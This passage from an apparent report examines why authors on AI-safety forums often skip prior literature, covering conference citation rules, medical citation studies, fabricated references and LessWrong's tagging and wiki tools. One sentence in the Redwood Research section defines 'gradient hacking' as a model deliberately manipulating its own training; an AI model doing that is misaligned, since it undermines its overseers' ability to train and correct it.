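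Hadfield-Menell and Habryka disagree about how much training researchers need to avoid such errors. Hadfield-Menell values MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, but compares it to a master's degree and thinks a PhD teaches more care. Habryka thinks that people could learn the same skills in about a year, and that MATS followed by a job in a good team is much better than a PhD. He names several mentors he admires who have no PhD, including Chris Olah and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

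Another participant pointed out that a list of exceptional people doesn't show what ordinary authors need. But a doctorate doesn't guarantee careful reading. Lawrence Chan said that he constantly reads machine-learning papers whose authors clearly read only the abstract of something they cite. Lack of training probably explains why some beginners miss the literature, but it is a much weaker explanation for omissions by experienced researchers.

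### Different words for the same idea

Even an author who searches carefully can miss prior work by using the wrong search terms. The EA Forum post *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent* repeats a common criticism that academics have often studied similar ideas to those popular in the community, and studied them better, under other names. The post adds that the community sometimes fixes on a single academic idea and ignores the competing ones, and proposes that users build a database to match the community's terms with academic terms.

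Hanson's "near-far mode", the idea that people think differently about close and distant things, is an example of how one source can be used in place of a literature. He took the idea from a review paper on psychological distance and introduced it to the community, where it inspired many posts about how people think. According to a forum user who examined this history, those posts seldom referred to any other academic study, and the community was building "our own separated literature database". An author who searches for "near mode" today will find plenty of earlier work, nearly all of it by other forum users, and may reasonably conclude that the search is finished.

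Differences in vocabulary explain Casper's example of "superposition" and "entanglement" well, since searching for one word doesn't lead to the other. An author who searches twice with the wrong terms and finds nothing can also come to believe that academia has nothing to offer. Not reading a field can in turn create differences in vocabulary, because authors invent their own terms for its ideas, which makes searching harder for the next author. Kran complained of papers whose authors introduced LessWrong notation into 60-year-old fields without understanding what was already there.

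### The EA Forum debate about thinking first

Some people put off reading the literature on purpose. *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature*, an EA Forum post, leans towards letting people write about topics they haven't read up on, though ideally they would then do the reading and revise their draft before publishing it. Working something out for yourself is a good way to understand it, and the post adds that highly creative computer scientists often describe reinventing things from scratch.

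The author's most interesting argument is an analogy with bagging, a machine-learning method that trains many models on different samples of the data and combines their answers. The combination often beats one complex model trained on all the data. Similarly, a group whose members each know part of a subject may do better than one whose members have all read the same papers.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. If $n$ people make estimates whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

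$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Reading the same papers may raise $\rho$, and then extra people add less. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. A comment under the post imagines a crowd guessing the weight of a large object that only a few experts know is hollow. If the object looks like it weighs 100 kg but actually weighs 40, and the guesses scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of 100 independent guesses will almost certainly fall between 94 and 106. One expert who guesses 55 is much closer. Similarly, averaging can't remove an error that everyone on the forum shares because they all missed the same published result.

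One commenter thought reading prior work clearly does more good than harm, because most uninformed posts "are not creative, but simply miss key considerations". They expected a forum that welcomed such posts to get a few new insights and a lot of weak posts, and to lose readers who were short of time. Another replied that a person can notice a new consideration without knowing the old ones, and suggested separating coming up with raw ideas from drawing conclusions. The first commenter agreed in principle but said that in practice, including in academia, ignorance is more often a problem than an advantage.

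Both sides relied on anecdotes. A commenter quoted Richard Hamming, a Turing Award winner, on how experts dismiss whatever doesn't fit their way of looking at things. The commenter also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on newcomers who quickly solve problems that have stalled others for months, but then discovered that the two men had shared an office, so their opinions may not be independent. Hamming also thought that wide knowledge helps people be creative if they have examined it from many angles.

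Bagging is an awkward example for those who want to think before reading prior work. A commenter quoted a statistician who thought it looked "really crazy" at first, although he had co-written a book on the bootstrap, an established technique for resampling data. But Leo Breiman invented bagging by applying the bootstrap to a new purpose, so he needed to know the earlier method.

Commenters on Hanson's essay had a similar argument. One feared that requiring expertise would shut out people from other fields, who can sometimes rescue a discipline. The same commenter claimed that any mathematician could resolve Zeno's paradox in one minute, and that anyone familiar with language models could solve all the remaining mysteries of epistemology. Outsiders do sometimes see what a field has missed, but a few hours reading the philosophers' objections would probably lead the commenter to make more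 modest claims. In any case, under Hanson's norm authors only have to engage with the closest earlier works, which takes much less than mastering a field.

### When an easy post displaces a better paper

The EA Forum post describes a possible risk of the advice to write first. A post is easier to find and read than a journal paper, so it may reach more people and influence the community's decisions more than it deserves. But people who would otherwise spend the time on Facebook may be better off with the post. The EA Forum post suggests that writers state at the top how confident they are.

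A commenter doubted that such labels work, because people remember a claim and forget where it came from. When asked for evidence, the commenter only vaguely recalled seeing tentative posts cited as authorities, and couldn't remember which ones. Someone who had studied misinformation as a psychology student then cited an experiment on how people keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. Warning people in advance with a specific explanation of this effect reduced their reliance but didn't eliminate it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts helped less.

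The experiment tested false information that was later retracted, and a post labeled speculative may affect readers differently. Still, the result suggests that the label "I haven't checked the literature" only partly protects readers. One participant therefore proposed paying someone to review the literature behind posts that their authors had marked as tentative but that had become popular and seemed likely to affect decisions. According to the model, hours of review are worth most on such posts because they have the most readers.

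Another suggestion was to let the amount of reading depend on the claim. Someone with a quick idea and little confidence in it can leave the reading to whoever wants to take the idea further, but someone who spends many hours arguing confidently against expert opinion should first read the experts closely and perhaps talk to one who disagrees.

### Weeks lost at Redwood Research

A Redwood Research project on adversarial training is a partial test of whether researchers can put off reading prior work. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, would never continue a story with someone getting injured. The project fell short of that aim, although a leading machine-learning conference accepted the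 paper about it.

Jacob Steinhardt, who advised on the follow-up work, wrote in an EA Forum comment that the team tried simpler versions of the problem but stopped after several months of disappointing progress. He thought the team should have been able to make that decision after one or two months. He attributed "some of the slowness" to unfamiliarity with the literature, and gave the example of being stuck for a few weeks on something "isomorphic to a standard gradient hacking issue".

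Steinhardt's wording is puzzling, because "gradient hacking" in alignment writing usually means that a model deliberately manipulates its own training. He may have meant gradient masking, a well-known trap in research on adversarial attacks, in which a model seems robust only because the attacker's method gets no useful signal about how to change the input. If so, a reader who searches for his phrase will find the wrong literature.

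The loss was large compared with the invented example. Three weeks of one person's full-time work is about 120 hours, so an 8-hour search saves time on average if it has a 7% chance of success. Authors who skip searches may therefore be underestimating $B$. But the team could not have known at the start which problem would hold it up, and a general literature review might not have prepared it for this one. The case mainly shows how much time a team can lose by not reading, or not asking a specialist, once it is stuck. People who advise starting first also expect researchers to go back and fill gaps as they appear, which this team did not do.

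Critics of Redwood on the EA Forum went further and called the original project's failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of failed attempts by other researchers. They thought a more thorough literature review or conversations with experts might have given the team a new approach. Steinhardt replied that the same could be said of any ambitious project that fails, and that people had advised him against many of his most successful projects for the same reason. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but worked too slowly. The critics answered that they did not object to the choice of problem, and conceded that more reading beforehand could make researchers dismiss ideas too easily.

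The critics also disagreed with another commenter about which literature the team should have read. They cited results on image classifiers. The commenter thought research on difficult examples for text models was more relevant, and noted that Meta and others had begun similar projects before Redwood did.

Steinhardt had the impression, though he wasn't completely certain, that Redwood came to care considerably more about related literature as a result. He guessed that it would be a lot faster a second time. His account is more useful than most in this debate because he worked on the project and describes a specific delay, but it is still one adviser's recollection.

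### Do alignment researchers build on each other's work?

Nate Soares wrote in a post that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his view, talented newcomers usually pursue their own directions and do little to speed up existing research programmes. If he is right, an author has less reason to search for earlier work, because even the closest post may be about a different question.

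One possible reason researchers don't build on each other's work is habit, since people who never explain how their work relates to anyone else's make it hard for others to continue it. Hadfield-Menell thought LessWrong had too many grandiose theories and too few incentives for "somewhat boring followups". A reply to Soares blamed the domain rather than this habit. When researchers don't agree on what the problem is or what would count as progress, one person's result may be useless to the next, even if both cite prior work well.

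Interpretability gives this reply some support. Researchers there share models and methods, and they build on each other's posts and papers. When Hadfield-Menell complained about the lack of incremental work, another participant was surprised, having seen lots of LessWrong posts that made very minor changes to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features. In 2025, Nanda complained that such work had become a fad. People on the same website evidently do write follow-ups when the subject lends itself to them. However, interpretability also has more academics and more refereed papers than the theoretical side of alignment, so its norms differ as well as its subject.

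### How to tell the explanations apart

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony. The campaigner is reporting other people's reasons from memory, and Hadfield-Menell and Habryka were describing a community during a quarrel about it. Authors may not know their own reasons well either, and "I wanted to think independently" is more flattering than "I couldn't be bothered". But the explanations predict different things.

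| Explanation | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| A search takes too long | Authors cite more prior work when searching becomes cheaper |
| Academia has nothing useful | Authors cite earlier forum posts but few papers |
| Reluctance to share credit | Authors' notes mention works that their posts leave out |
| Little training | The same authors cite better after a PhD or a good mentor |
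| Different vocabulary | Authors find the missing papers once they have the right search terms |
| Thinking afresh first | Authors add prior work in later versions |

AI tools have begun to test the first row. A commenter on Hanson's essay claimed that they make it 10 to 100 times easier to relate an essay to prior work, since an author can ask a chatbot whom the draft would cite if it were an academic paper. If the 8-hour search now takes 48 minutes and finds as much, the author in the example should do it even without a referee. If authors who have these tools still leave prior work out, search time was probably not the main reason.

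An experiment would be more convincing. Suppose 100 authors submit drafts, and a specialist gives a random half of them a list of the five closest earlier works. If authors with a list discuss those works much more often than the others do, the main obstacle was finding them. If they ignore the list, they probably expect no benefit from discussing prior work or think their readers don't want it. If 20 of the 50 authors with a list explained how their post relates to prior work, compared with 5 of the other 50, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 46. A third group given only academic search terms would show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the vocabulary.

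## How well do academic citation rules work, and should forums adopt them?

Referees at the big machine-learning conferences can reject papers for missing earlier work, which gives researchers a reason to look for it that forum authors lack. If this pressure works, forums could try to copy it. But the conferences require less than forum authors might think, and medical researchers, who work under similar rules, leave out most of the earlier studies they could cite.

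### What conferences ask about prior work

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading general conferences on machine learning, and ACL is the main one on language processing. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to cite and discuss any paper that influenced their own. It tells reviewers who doubt that a paper is new to give references, since authors can't easily answer a vague complaint. It also asks reviewers whether it is clear how the paper differs from earlier work. In theory papers, authors have to separate what they proved from what was already known. Authors who design a method for a practical use should compare it with whatever people outside machine learning already use.

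ICLR asks its reviewers whether a paper's approach is "well-placed in the literature", and shows them an example of a good review from an earlier conference. That reviewer noticed that one of the paper's theorems seemed to be in an older paper on linear programming, and asked whether the new version was an extension and whether the next theorem was completely new. A knowledgeable forum commenter might ask the same questions, but these authors had to answer them to get their paper accepted.

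ICML's 2025 review form had a box for essential references that the authors hadn't discussed. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the ACL conferences, lets reviewers search for related work but tells them to read the whole paper and form an impression first. A search might reveal who wrote the paper, which reviewers aren't supposed to know.

Authors can't compare their work with a paper that came out the night before the deadline, so conferences set a cutoff. NeurIPS 2026 generally treats papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous. Authors should still discuss them, but reviewers shouldn't reject a submission because of the comparison. ACL has used a cutoff of three months before the deadline. Both conferences apply the same cutoff to preprints and refereed papers. ICLR's 2026 rule was more lenient. It excused authors from comparing their work with anything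 published in the two months before the deadline, and with any preprint, however old, that had not also appeared in a refereed venue.

| Earlier work that a submission fails to discuss | Could NeurIPS reviewers reject it for this? | Could ICLR reviewers? |
|---|---|---|
| A refereed paper from a year earlier | Yes | Yes |
| A preprint from a year earlier | Yes | No |
| A refereed paper from after the cutoff | No | No |
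| A forum post from a year earlier | Unclear, since the rule is about "papers" | No |

Forum authors therefore get little protection from these rules. If someone publishes a result on the Alignment Forum, an academic who later reaches the same result independently can submit it to ICLR without mentioning the post. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite such work if they know of it, but reviewers can't require the citation.

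Reviewers also have little time to look for missing papers. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If a proper search takes 8 hours, as in the invented example of an author deciding whether to search, doing one for every review would add an average of about 34 hours to each reviewer's work, so most reviewers presumably rely on what they have already read.

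LessWrong could not have three referees review every post. Only 94 people wrote reviews of its 2024 posts, and each would have had to write about 154 reviews to cover all 4,826 posts from that year.

### How often do medical researchers cite earlier trials?

It's hard to test whether citation rules make machine learning authors learn the literature, because there is no agreed list of what each paper should have cited. Medicine has something close to one in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of the same treatment for the same condition. The list of trials in a meta-analysis shows which earlier trials each report could have cited.

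Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman used this in *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011). They took 227 meta-analyses, which covered 1,523 trials, and calculated for each trial

$$\text{citation index} = \frac{\text{earlier trials that the report cited}}{\text{earlier trials that it could have cited}}.$$

Earlier trials counted as predecessors only if they were more than a year older than the trial being reported. The median report cited 21% of its predecessors. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 254 cited none of them and 257 cited only one.

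Robinson and Goodman also calculated the share of earlier *patients* who had been in the cited trials, to check whether authors had picked out the few trials that mattered most. If a treatment has had four trials with 50 patients each and one with 800, an author who cites only the big one has cited 20% of the trials but covered 80% of the patients. In the real data, the median share of patients was 24%, hardly more than the share of trials. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, and it didn't rise when there were more to cite.

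The index doesn't measure whether authors knew about trials they didn't cite, and it would give a low score to a report that cites one good review in place of ten trials. Some of the trials also date from the 1960s, when searching meant going through printed indexes by hand. Trials published after 2000 cited 2.4 earlier ones on average, up from 1.5, which is a small improvement.

Mike Clarke and Iain Chalmers had tried a different test, which gives credit for citing reviews, in *Discussion Sections in Reports of Controlled Trials Published in General Medical Journals: Islands in Search of Continents?* (1998). They read all the reports of randomized trials in the May 1997 issues of five leading medical journals, looking for authors who added their new result to an up-to-date systematic review so that readers would know what all the trials together showed. Clarke, Chalmers and others later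 repeated the exercise three times.

| May issues | Trial reports | First trial on its question | Added its result to a review | Only mentioned a review | No systematic attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| 2001 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 2005 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2009 | 29 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 13 |

Of the 94 reports on trials that had predecessors, 3 met the standard, even though these journals have professional editors and demanding referees. Since 2001, CONSORT, medicine's main reporting guideline for trials, had also included an instruction to interpret results in the context of current evidence. By 2009 more authors at least mentioned a review, so habits were changing slowly.

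Ignoring earlier trials can waste a lot of work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery* (2005), Dean Fergusson and colleagues combined the results of 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery. The trials were published between 1987 and 2002, and the results were added in order of publication. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, the estimate of how much the drug reduced the need for blood transfusions had settled at an odds ratio of 0.25. If half of untreated patients need a transfusion, this means that only a fifth of treated patients do. Researchers then published 52 more trials. The median report cited 20% of the earlier trials, and only 7 of the 44 reports published after the largest trial, which had 1,784 patients, cited it.

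Some of the later trials may have had other purposes, and the drug's safety was still in doubt. But the median trial had only 64 patients. If 4% of patients die after such an operation, a trial of that size will have about one death in each group, far too few to detect a moderate increase. In a trial of 2,331 patients reported in 2008, more people died on aprotinin than on two alternative drugs. Someone who had read the earlier trials would have known that the transfusion question was settled and that the safety question needed a much bigger trial.

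None of these studies compares authors who had to discuss prior work with authors who didn't, so citation might be rarer still without the rules. But I would be surprised

 if a forum without referees did better by copying them.

### Misquoted and invented references

A citation also helps readers only if the source supports the claim. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 statements in medical papers against the works they cited. About 17% of the statements were wrong, including about 8% that were seriously wrong, and the review found no significant improvement over time. If errors are independent, a related-work section with six such statements has a 67% chance of containing at least one error and a 39% chance of containing a serious one.

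The researcher who campaigned for related-work sections in 2022 has since refereed for machine-learning conferences, and says many of the sections there "flagrantly misrepresent" the work they cite or suggest that the author read only the abstract. This is one referee's impression rather than a count, but it agrees with the medical figures.

Language models have added a cruder error, references to works that don't exist. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it checked (about 1%). GPTZero profits from such findings, but anyone can look up whether a paper exists. If the papers average 40 references each, that is about one fabrication in 2,000 references, so authors probably misdescribe real papers far more often than they cite imaginary ones.

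Still, a fabricated reference shows that the author didn't read the source, since it doesn't exist, and that no reviewer caught this. An author who misquotes a real paper may have read it and misunderstood it. NeurIPS now warns authors that there have been many fabricated references in literature reviews and that they violate its code of conduct. ICML (2026) classes submitting low-quality AI-generated content as misconduct. These rules should reduce fabrication, which software can detect by looking up titles, but detecting a misdescription of a real paper requires someone who has read it.

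### Why the campaigner changed course

In 2022, the campaigner hoped that related-work sections would make forum authors read academic work and make academics more willing to engage with theirs. By 2026, both reasons had weakened. AI safety had become a more mainstream academic subject, so its researchers had less need to win academics over. Authors who had to write a related-work section learned some other researchers' names but rarely searched systematically, and a language model can now write the section for them. The campaigner had also underestimated how hard it is to know a literature when there are so many papers and most researchers rightly spend most of their time on their own work. The campaigner now expects to do more good by teaching junior researchers how to read papers, or by writing literature reviews for others.

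The medical evidence supports the campaigner's pessimism about making authors read prior work. But a note relating a post to prior work also lets readers check what is new, even if the author learned little from writing it. The campaigner's argument about whether to push for more related-work sections than researchers already write mostly does not address this benefit.

Language models reduce the benefit of citation rules. If an author pastes in a plausible generated paragraph about three papers, readers may spend longer checking it than the author spent producing it. A short note about one paper the author has read is more useful than a page of generated text.

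### What other forum users want

In the dispute over activation steering, Dan Hendrycks wanted roughly what a conference would want, including experiments against the closest rival method. "Alignment gaps" asks only for a quick search with similar keywords and some response to any work that looks close. Hanson's norm falls between these, since it requires authors to respond to the closest work but not to run new experiments.

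The keyword search takes little effort, and it would have found some of what Wentworth missed. It fails when two fields use different words, as with "superposition" and "entanglement". Experiments can take weeks, and most forum authors would rather not publish than run them. They make sense when an author claims that a method works better than others, but an author who only claims to have found an interesting effect can reasonably leave them to a later paper.

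Some people would rather leave it to commenters to point out missing references. In the steering thread, one commenter suggested thinking of a LessWrong post as a submission to a journal. On this view, a comment about a missing reference is an ordinary part of review, and the post isn't finished when it is first published. The same commenter thought the site lacked a good way to mark finished work.

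This depends on specialists being willing to comment. Jacob Steinhardt thought Hendrycks was the only one to raise the issue because everyone else with the expertise had "given up or judged it not worth their time", largely in reaction to the kind of response Hendrycks was getting. Steinhardt couldn't know why others stayed silent. But the response was partly about Hendrycks's misreading of the post's format, and a specialist with ten spare minutes might well prefer to avoid such an argument.

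In an EA Forum defense of peer review, a PhD student pointed out that authors take commenters less seriously than referees because commenters can't prevent publication. If an author and a commenter argue until the replies are nested six levels deep, the post stands and nobody reads the argument. The student also described how a doubtful claim can become accepted. A post makes it sound plausible, researchers call it worth looking into, others hear this often enough to think it is probably true, and eventually people build on it. The false claim about coherence theorems spread in much this way, although Thornley found it in papers as well as posts.

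Another commenter in the steering thread thought it "kind of silly" to hold LessWrong posts to the standard of a refereed journal, because "this is a forum, not a journal". That is a good reason not to demand experiments or a complete survey, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving out two sentences about a paper the author already knows, since those sentences take a few minutes to write.

### From post to paper

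Forums might avoid most of this conflict if authors posted first and wrote a proper related-work section when they turned the post into a paper. Commenters could suggest missing references in the meantime. The steering and grokking projects both followed this route, and each paper explained its relation to earlier work much better than the post had.

NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper that is already online under their names, even on a personal website or social media, though it may object to aggressive advertising during review. It also tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for having no experiments, which should help researchers whose work resembles Wentworth's or Garrabrant's.

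But most posts never become papers, and readers of the original post may not know that a better version exists. Preprints don't have to satisfy a referee either, so the improvement may come from authors who expect to submit their work somewhere. An author who turns a post into a paper should at least link the post to the paper's related-work section.

In a forum discussion about reviewing alignment research, one participant listed reasons researchers don't submit to refereed venues. A decision within four months counts as fast. Most referees know little about alignment, so they complain about side issues, and many put in little effort. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write a paper that a conference will accept, and they give up after a bad experience.

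This participant was considering a new alignment journal that would pay for careful reviews. The journal would reject unsuitable papers within a week, return first reviews within two weeks, and accept submissions as ordinary Google documents. In the most ambitious version, people would bet on each paper's eventual impact, and reviewers who forecast well would gain influence. Another participant replied that several people had suggested journals or conferences before and nothing had come of it.

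Paying referees would address the shortage of effort better than asking for volunteers. To take invented figures, if three referees each spend 10 hours on a paper at $100 an hour, a journal with 100 submissions a year needs $300,000 for reviews alone. A funder could afford that, but 100 papers is only a small fraction of what the forums publish. The journal would also need referees from outside alignment, since a referee who has read the same posts as the author will tend to miss the same papers.

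The PhD student sensibly said that researchers should pay attention to unrefereed claims that would matter if true, and try to turn them into papers. Funders and policymakers, who can't check the technical work themselves, should wait for those papers. On this view, a forum post can be rough as long as nobody mistakes it for a settled result.

### Reviewing posts after publication

LessWrong already reviews some posts a year or so after publication. Rohin Shah was sceptical about extending this to alignment research more generally. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, but he would find comments on the details more useful. He also thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the problems he saw. Shah did review papers privately for their authors, but doing so publicly might take ten times as much work,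 because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

Another participant objected that reviewers don't have to be better than authors if they tend to make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The objection seems stronger than he allowed when the mistake is missing prior work. A statistician who couldn't judge an alignment argument as a whole might still recognise one of its theorems from a textbook.

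A participant who helped to run the LessWrong review thought that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication, and judgements of a post's importance a couple of years later. Checking for prior work is useful at both times. An early check can save the author from building on a result that someone has already refuted. Checking later takes much less work, because reviewers can limit it to the posts that people still read. Users reviewed 196 posts from 2024. If a specialist spent 8 hours searching for each post's closest predecessor, all 196 would take 1,568 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

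Another participant proposed a larger change, in which authors could label posts as research and other users could write structured reviews of them, separate from ordinary comments. The reviews would have required sections, one of which could cover prior work. The forum would rank these posts by reviewers' ratings and by how often later posts linked to them, not by upvotes. Ranking by links would reward posts that others build on, but it would also favour well-known authors and give friends a reason to link to each other. Busy researchers would still have to write the reviews, which is the part Shah doubted.

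### Teaching people to search

If authors lack skill more than goodwill, guides may help more than rules. *Literature review for academic outsiders*, a LessWrong post, is for people who have never set foot on a campus. Its author once tried to design a package manager, a program that installs other programs, and filled many pages with ideas about conflicts between programs without looking at how existing package managers handled them. Reviewing notes from 2015, the author found that ignoring prior work had been the most common mistake. The post recommends treating certain moments, such as getting stuck or having an attractive new idea, as cues to search.

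It also follows one search from start to finish. The author wanted to know why some people seem to find satisfaction in terrible situations, such as the First World War, but didn't know what researchers called this. A search for soldiers' attitudes toward war led to a 1949 study of American soldiers with a chapter on morale, which was the term the author needed. But the study was about short bursts of extreme danger, and the author cared about long isolation. After trying spies and undercover police officers, the author searched for "missionary morale" and found a 1920 book on the subject. Few guides show this kind of trial and error, which forum writers need when their vocabulary doesn't match the academic one.

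Slama (2020), in *OpenAI Scholars*, wrote a guide to literature reviews, her least favourite part of research, just after finishing a PhD. A search for a few terms from her project had returned 105,000 papers, which would take 288 years to read at one a day. The LessWrong version, *How to not do a literature review*, recommends starting with a goal and, as the last step, stopping the review. Slama had put 50 papers into a spreadsheet before realising that she had no goal. She then drafted her project proposal from memory, and the gaps in the draft gave her specific questions to look up.

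She thinks it is even better to avoid the need for most big reviews by following good researchers online and filing useful papers as they appear. She also called several authors to ask about their work, and found their papers much easier to read afterwards. This is good advice for someone who will stay in one field, but it is less useful to a forum author who writes about decision theory one month and neural networks the next.

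A commenter pointed out that Slama had written her guide to literature reviews without checking for earlier ones, though Google Scholar already listed many. She added a note to the post acknowledging this, and replied that the top results were about writing a formal review, while she wanted to help people get to know a new field. This is a small example of commenters doing a referee's job properly, because the criticism was specific and Slama answered it by explaining how her guide differed.

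Neither guide comes with evidence that its readers search better afterwards. A few early-career researchers held five practice sessions on literature reviews, with three to six people in each. They reported that many of the benefits were better intuitions or small details of technique. These are hard to learn from a written guide, which is an argument for practising with other people. But with so few participants and no comparison group, it's hard to say how much anyone improved.

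### Which rules would work without an editor?

An editor can refuse to publish a paper, but forum readers can only check a post, object to it and vote. A forum's citation rule therefore needs to be one whose violations readers can easily spot and prove.

The rule against fabricated references is clearly worth adopting. LessWrong already screens posts for AI-written text, and it could also look up each reference before publication and ask the author about any it can't find.

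NeurIPS requires reviewers who doubt a paper's novelty to support their doubts with references, and the same rule would work well on forums. Someone who recognises an old result can usually name the paper, and without a reference the author can't act on a comment like "academics solved this decades ago". The rule would also have shortened the argument over Casper's list, where a commenter had to ask for a single example of duplicated work.

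Readers can also enforce the central requirement that authors name the closest earlier work and explain the difference. They can see whether a post does this, and they can refute a mistaken claim by citing one older paper. Authors who find nothing could state where they searched and which terms they used, as *The Lancet* asks researchers to do. If an author wrote "I spent an hour on Google Scholar looking for 'superposition' in neural networks", a reader could reply that the word to try is "entanglement".

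Forums can't enforce a rule that authors must cite everything that influenced them, and conferences can't really either, since only the author knows what those influences were. Conferences can at least attach names to the work. ICLR publishes the author names for every paper after review, even rejected ones, because it thinks people who ask for reviewers' time should take responsibility for what they submit. Most forum authors already post under a lasting name, so a false claim to be first can damage their reputations too.

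Cutoff dates aren't much use on a forum. Conferences need them because reviewers judge a paper as it stood at the deadline, but a forum author can edit a post at any time. Authors could add a relevant paper when someone points it out, as Turner's and Arditi's teams did.

A forum rule requiring a note that relates a post to earlier work should cover only posts that present research. If moderators rejected newcomers' posts for lacking the note while established authors posted without one, newcomers would reasonably conclude that it was a formality. It would be better to start with the small group of people who write much of the theoretical work, since others learn what a research post looks like by reading theirs.

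## Can tags, wikis and hand-written surveys make prior work easy to find?

Expecting authors to name the closest earlier work is fairer if they can find it in an hour than if it takes them a week. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, which helps, but most of their search tools work best for someone who already knows what other people call the idea.

### Searching the forums

LessWrong's search bar covers wiki pages and tags as well as posts, according to a reply under the site's *Tagging FAQ*. In *LessWrong's UX may not be living up to its ideas*, a user complained that specific posts are very hard to find with the search bar, and that they often couldn't find half-remembered articles even when they seemed to recall enough detail. A commenter agreed that the search was poor and recommended Google, which can restrict results to one website, but said that asking a language model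 to search LessWrong is often faster than using Google.

The user was looking for posts they had already read, so they knew when the search had failed. An author checking for prior work usually doesn't know whether any exists, so if the search finds nothing, they can't tell whether it missed a post or the idea is new.

Academic indexes such as Google Scholar are a poor substitute because they mainly cover scholarly papers. Scholar may list the title of a forum post that a paper cited, but an author can't rely on it to search the text of posts. LessWrong's search covers only material on the site. An author therefore needs at least two searches, probably with different words in each.

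### How wikitags work

LessWrong labels posts by topic with wikitags. Each wikitag has its own page, which lists the posts with that label and may explain the topic. The *Tagging FAQ* describes the system as an attempt to keep good posts in use for longer, so that people can build on what others have written.

Any user can tag any post or create a new tag, and the LessWrong team reviews new tags. Adding a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant to the post. Other users can vote for or against it, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The tag stays as long as the total is positive. For example, if a long-standing user adds a tag with a vote worth 5, and two newcomers vote against it with votes worth 1 each, the total is 3 and the tag stays unless the team overrules the vote.

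By default, a tag's page shows the posts with the highest totals first. *Quick Guide to Tagging* says the total should reflect how good and important a post is, as well as how well the tag fits. This order suits a reader who wants an introduction to a topic. But an author checking for prior work wants the post most similar to their own, which may be an obscure one near the bottom of the page. That post may not be on the page at all, because users don't have to tag low-quality posts, and a badly written post can still be the first to make an argument.

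The order is also unreliable when few people vote. *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)*, written while the system was under discussion, predicted that at least half of the tag pages would attract few people. It suggested that sorting by karma would work better on pages where only a couple of users had voted.

A new tag should have at least three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. This keeps the number of tags manageable, but an argument made in only one post won't have its own tag, so an author who needs that post has to look under a broader tag. The user who complained about search also found the existing tags too broad to be very helpful. The commenter replied that very specific tags never seem to work, because they take time to maintain and nobody can be sure of having found all the related ones.

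Many posts also lack tags they should have. *Please tag your posts*, on the EA Forum, argues that authors could tag a post in less than a minute, while a reader may spend hours guessing the search terms for an untagged one. As with a literature search, the author does the work and readers get most of the benefit. At a minute per post, users could have tagged all 4,826 LessWrong posts from 2024 in only about 80 hours. LessWrong also has an AI system that applies tags. The commenter thought it worked well but would probably be less accurate if there were many more tags.

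The log on the Alignment Forum's *Academic Papers* tag page suggests how incomplete a tag can be. It shows 14 posts added in a little under a year, up to spring 2025. Thousands of posts appeared in that period, and far more than 14 of them must have been about academic papers. An author who relied on this tag to find forum discussions of a paper would miss most of them.

According to the FAQ, users also can't tag an outside paper, although they can list it by hand in the text of a wikitag's page. In reply to a question about references, someone recommended adding a paragraph to explain why the source is relevant. A page written this way would be much like a related-work section for a whole topic, and every later author could reuse it.

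### What the Arbital import changed

In February 2025, the LessWrong team worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, to move the public pages of the website Arbital to LessWrong. Arbital's founders had hoped to create a successor to Wikipedia, but stopped developing the site in 2017. By then, Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on subjects related to alignment. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the old site no longer let people register or log in, and loaded slowly if it loaded at all.

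Authors can now find these pages through LessWrong's own search, but they may still need to know the old names. One recommended page, "Context disaster", is about whether an AI system that behaves well in training will still do so when it is much smarter and in use. According to the announcement, people would now call this "misgeneralization". Someone who knows only the newer word could easily miss the page, so mentioning that word may help an author more than a much longer explanation of the idea would.

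The team also let users write "lenses", alternative versions of a wiki page that appear as tabs. One reply said this was meant to avoid a problem on Wikipedia, where an expert who rewrites a page often has to argue with whoever wrote the previous version. A lens leaves the old version in place, and can become the main version if readers prefer it. Another commenter remembered lenses as versions for different readers, such as programmers or professors. A control theorist could therefore write a lens that explains a forum idea in control-theory terms and cites the standard papers.

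Users can also create wiki pages that aren't tags, and link to pages that nobody has written yet. These links appear in red, which shows editors where an explanation is missing.

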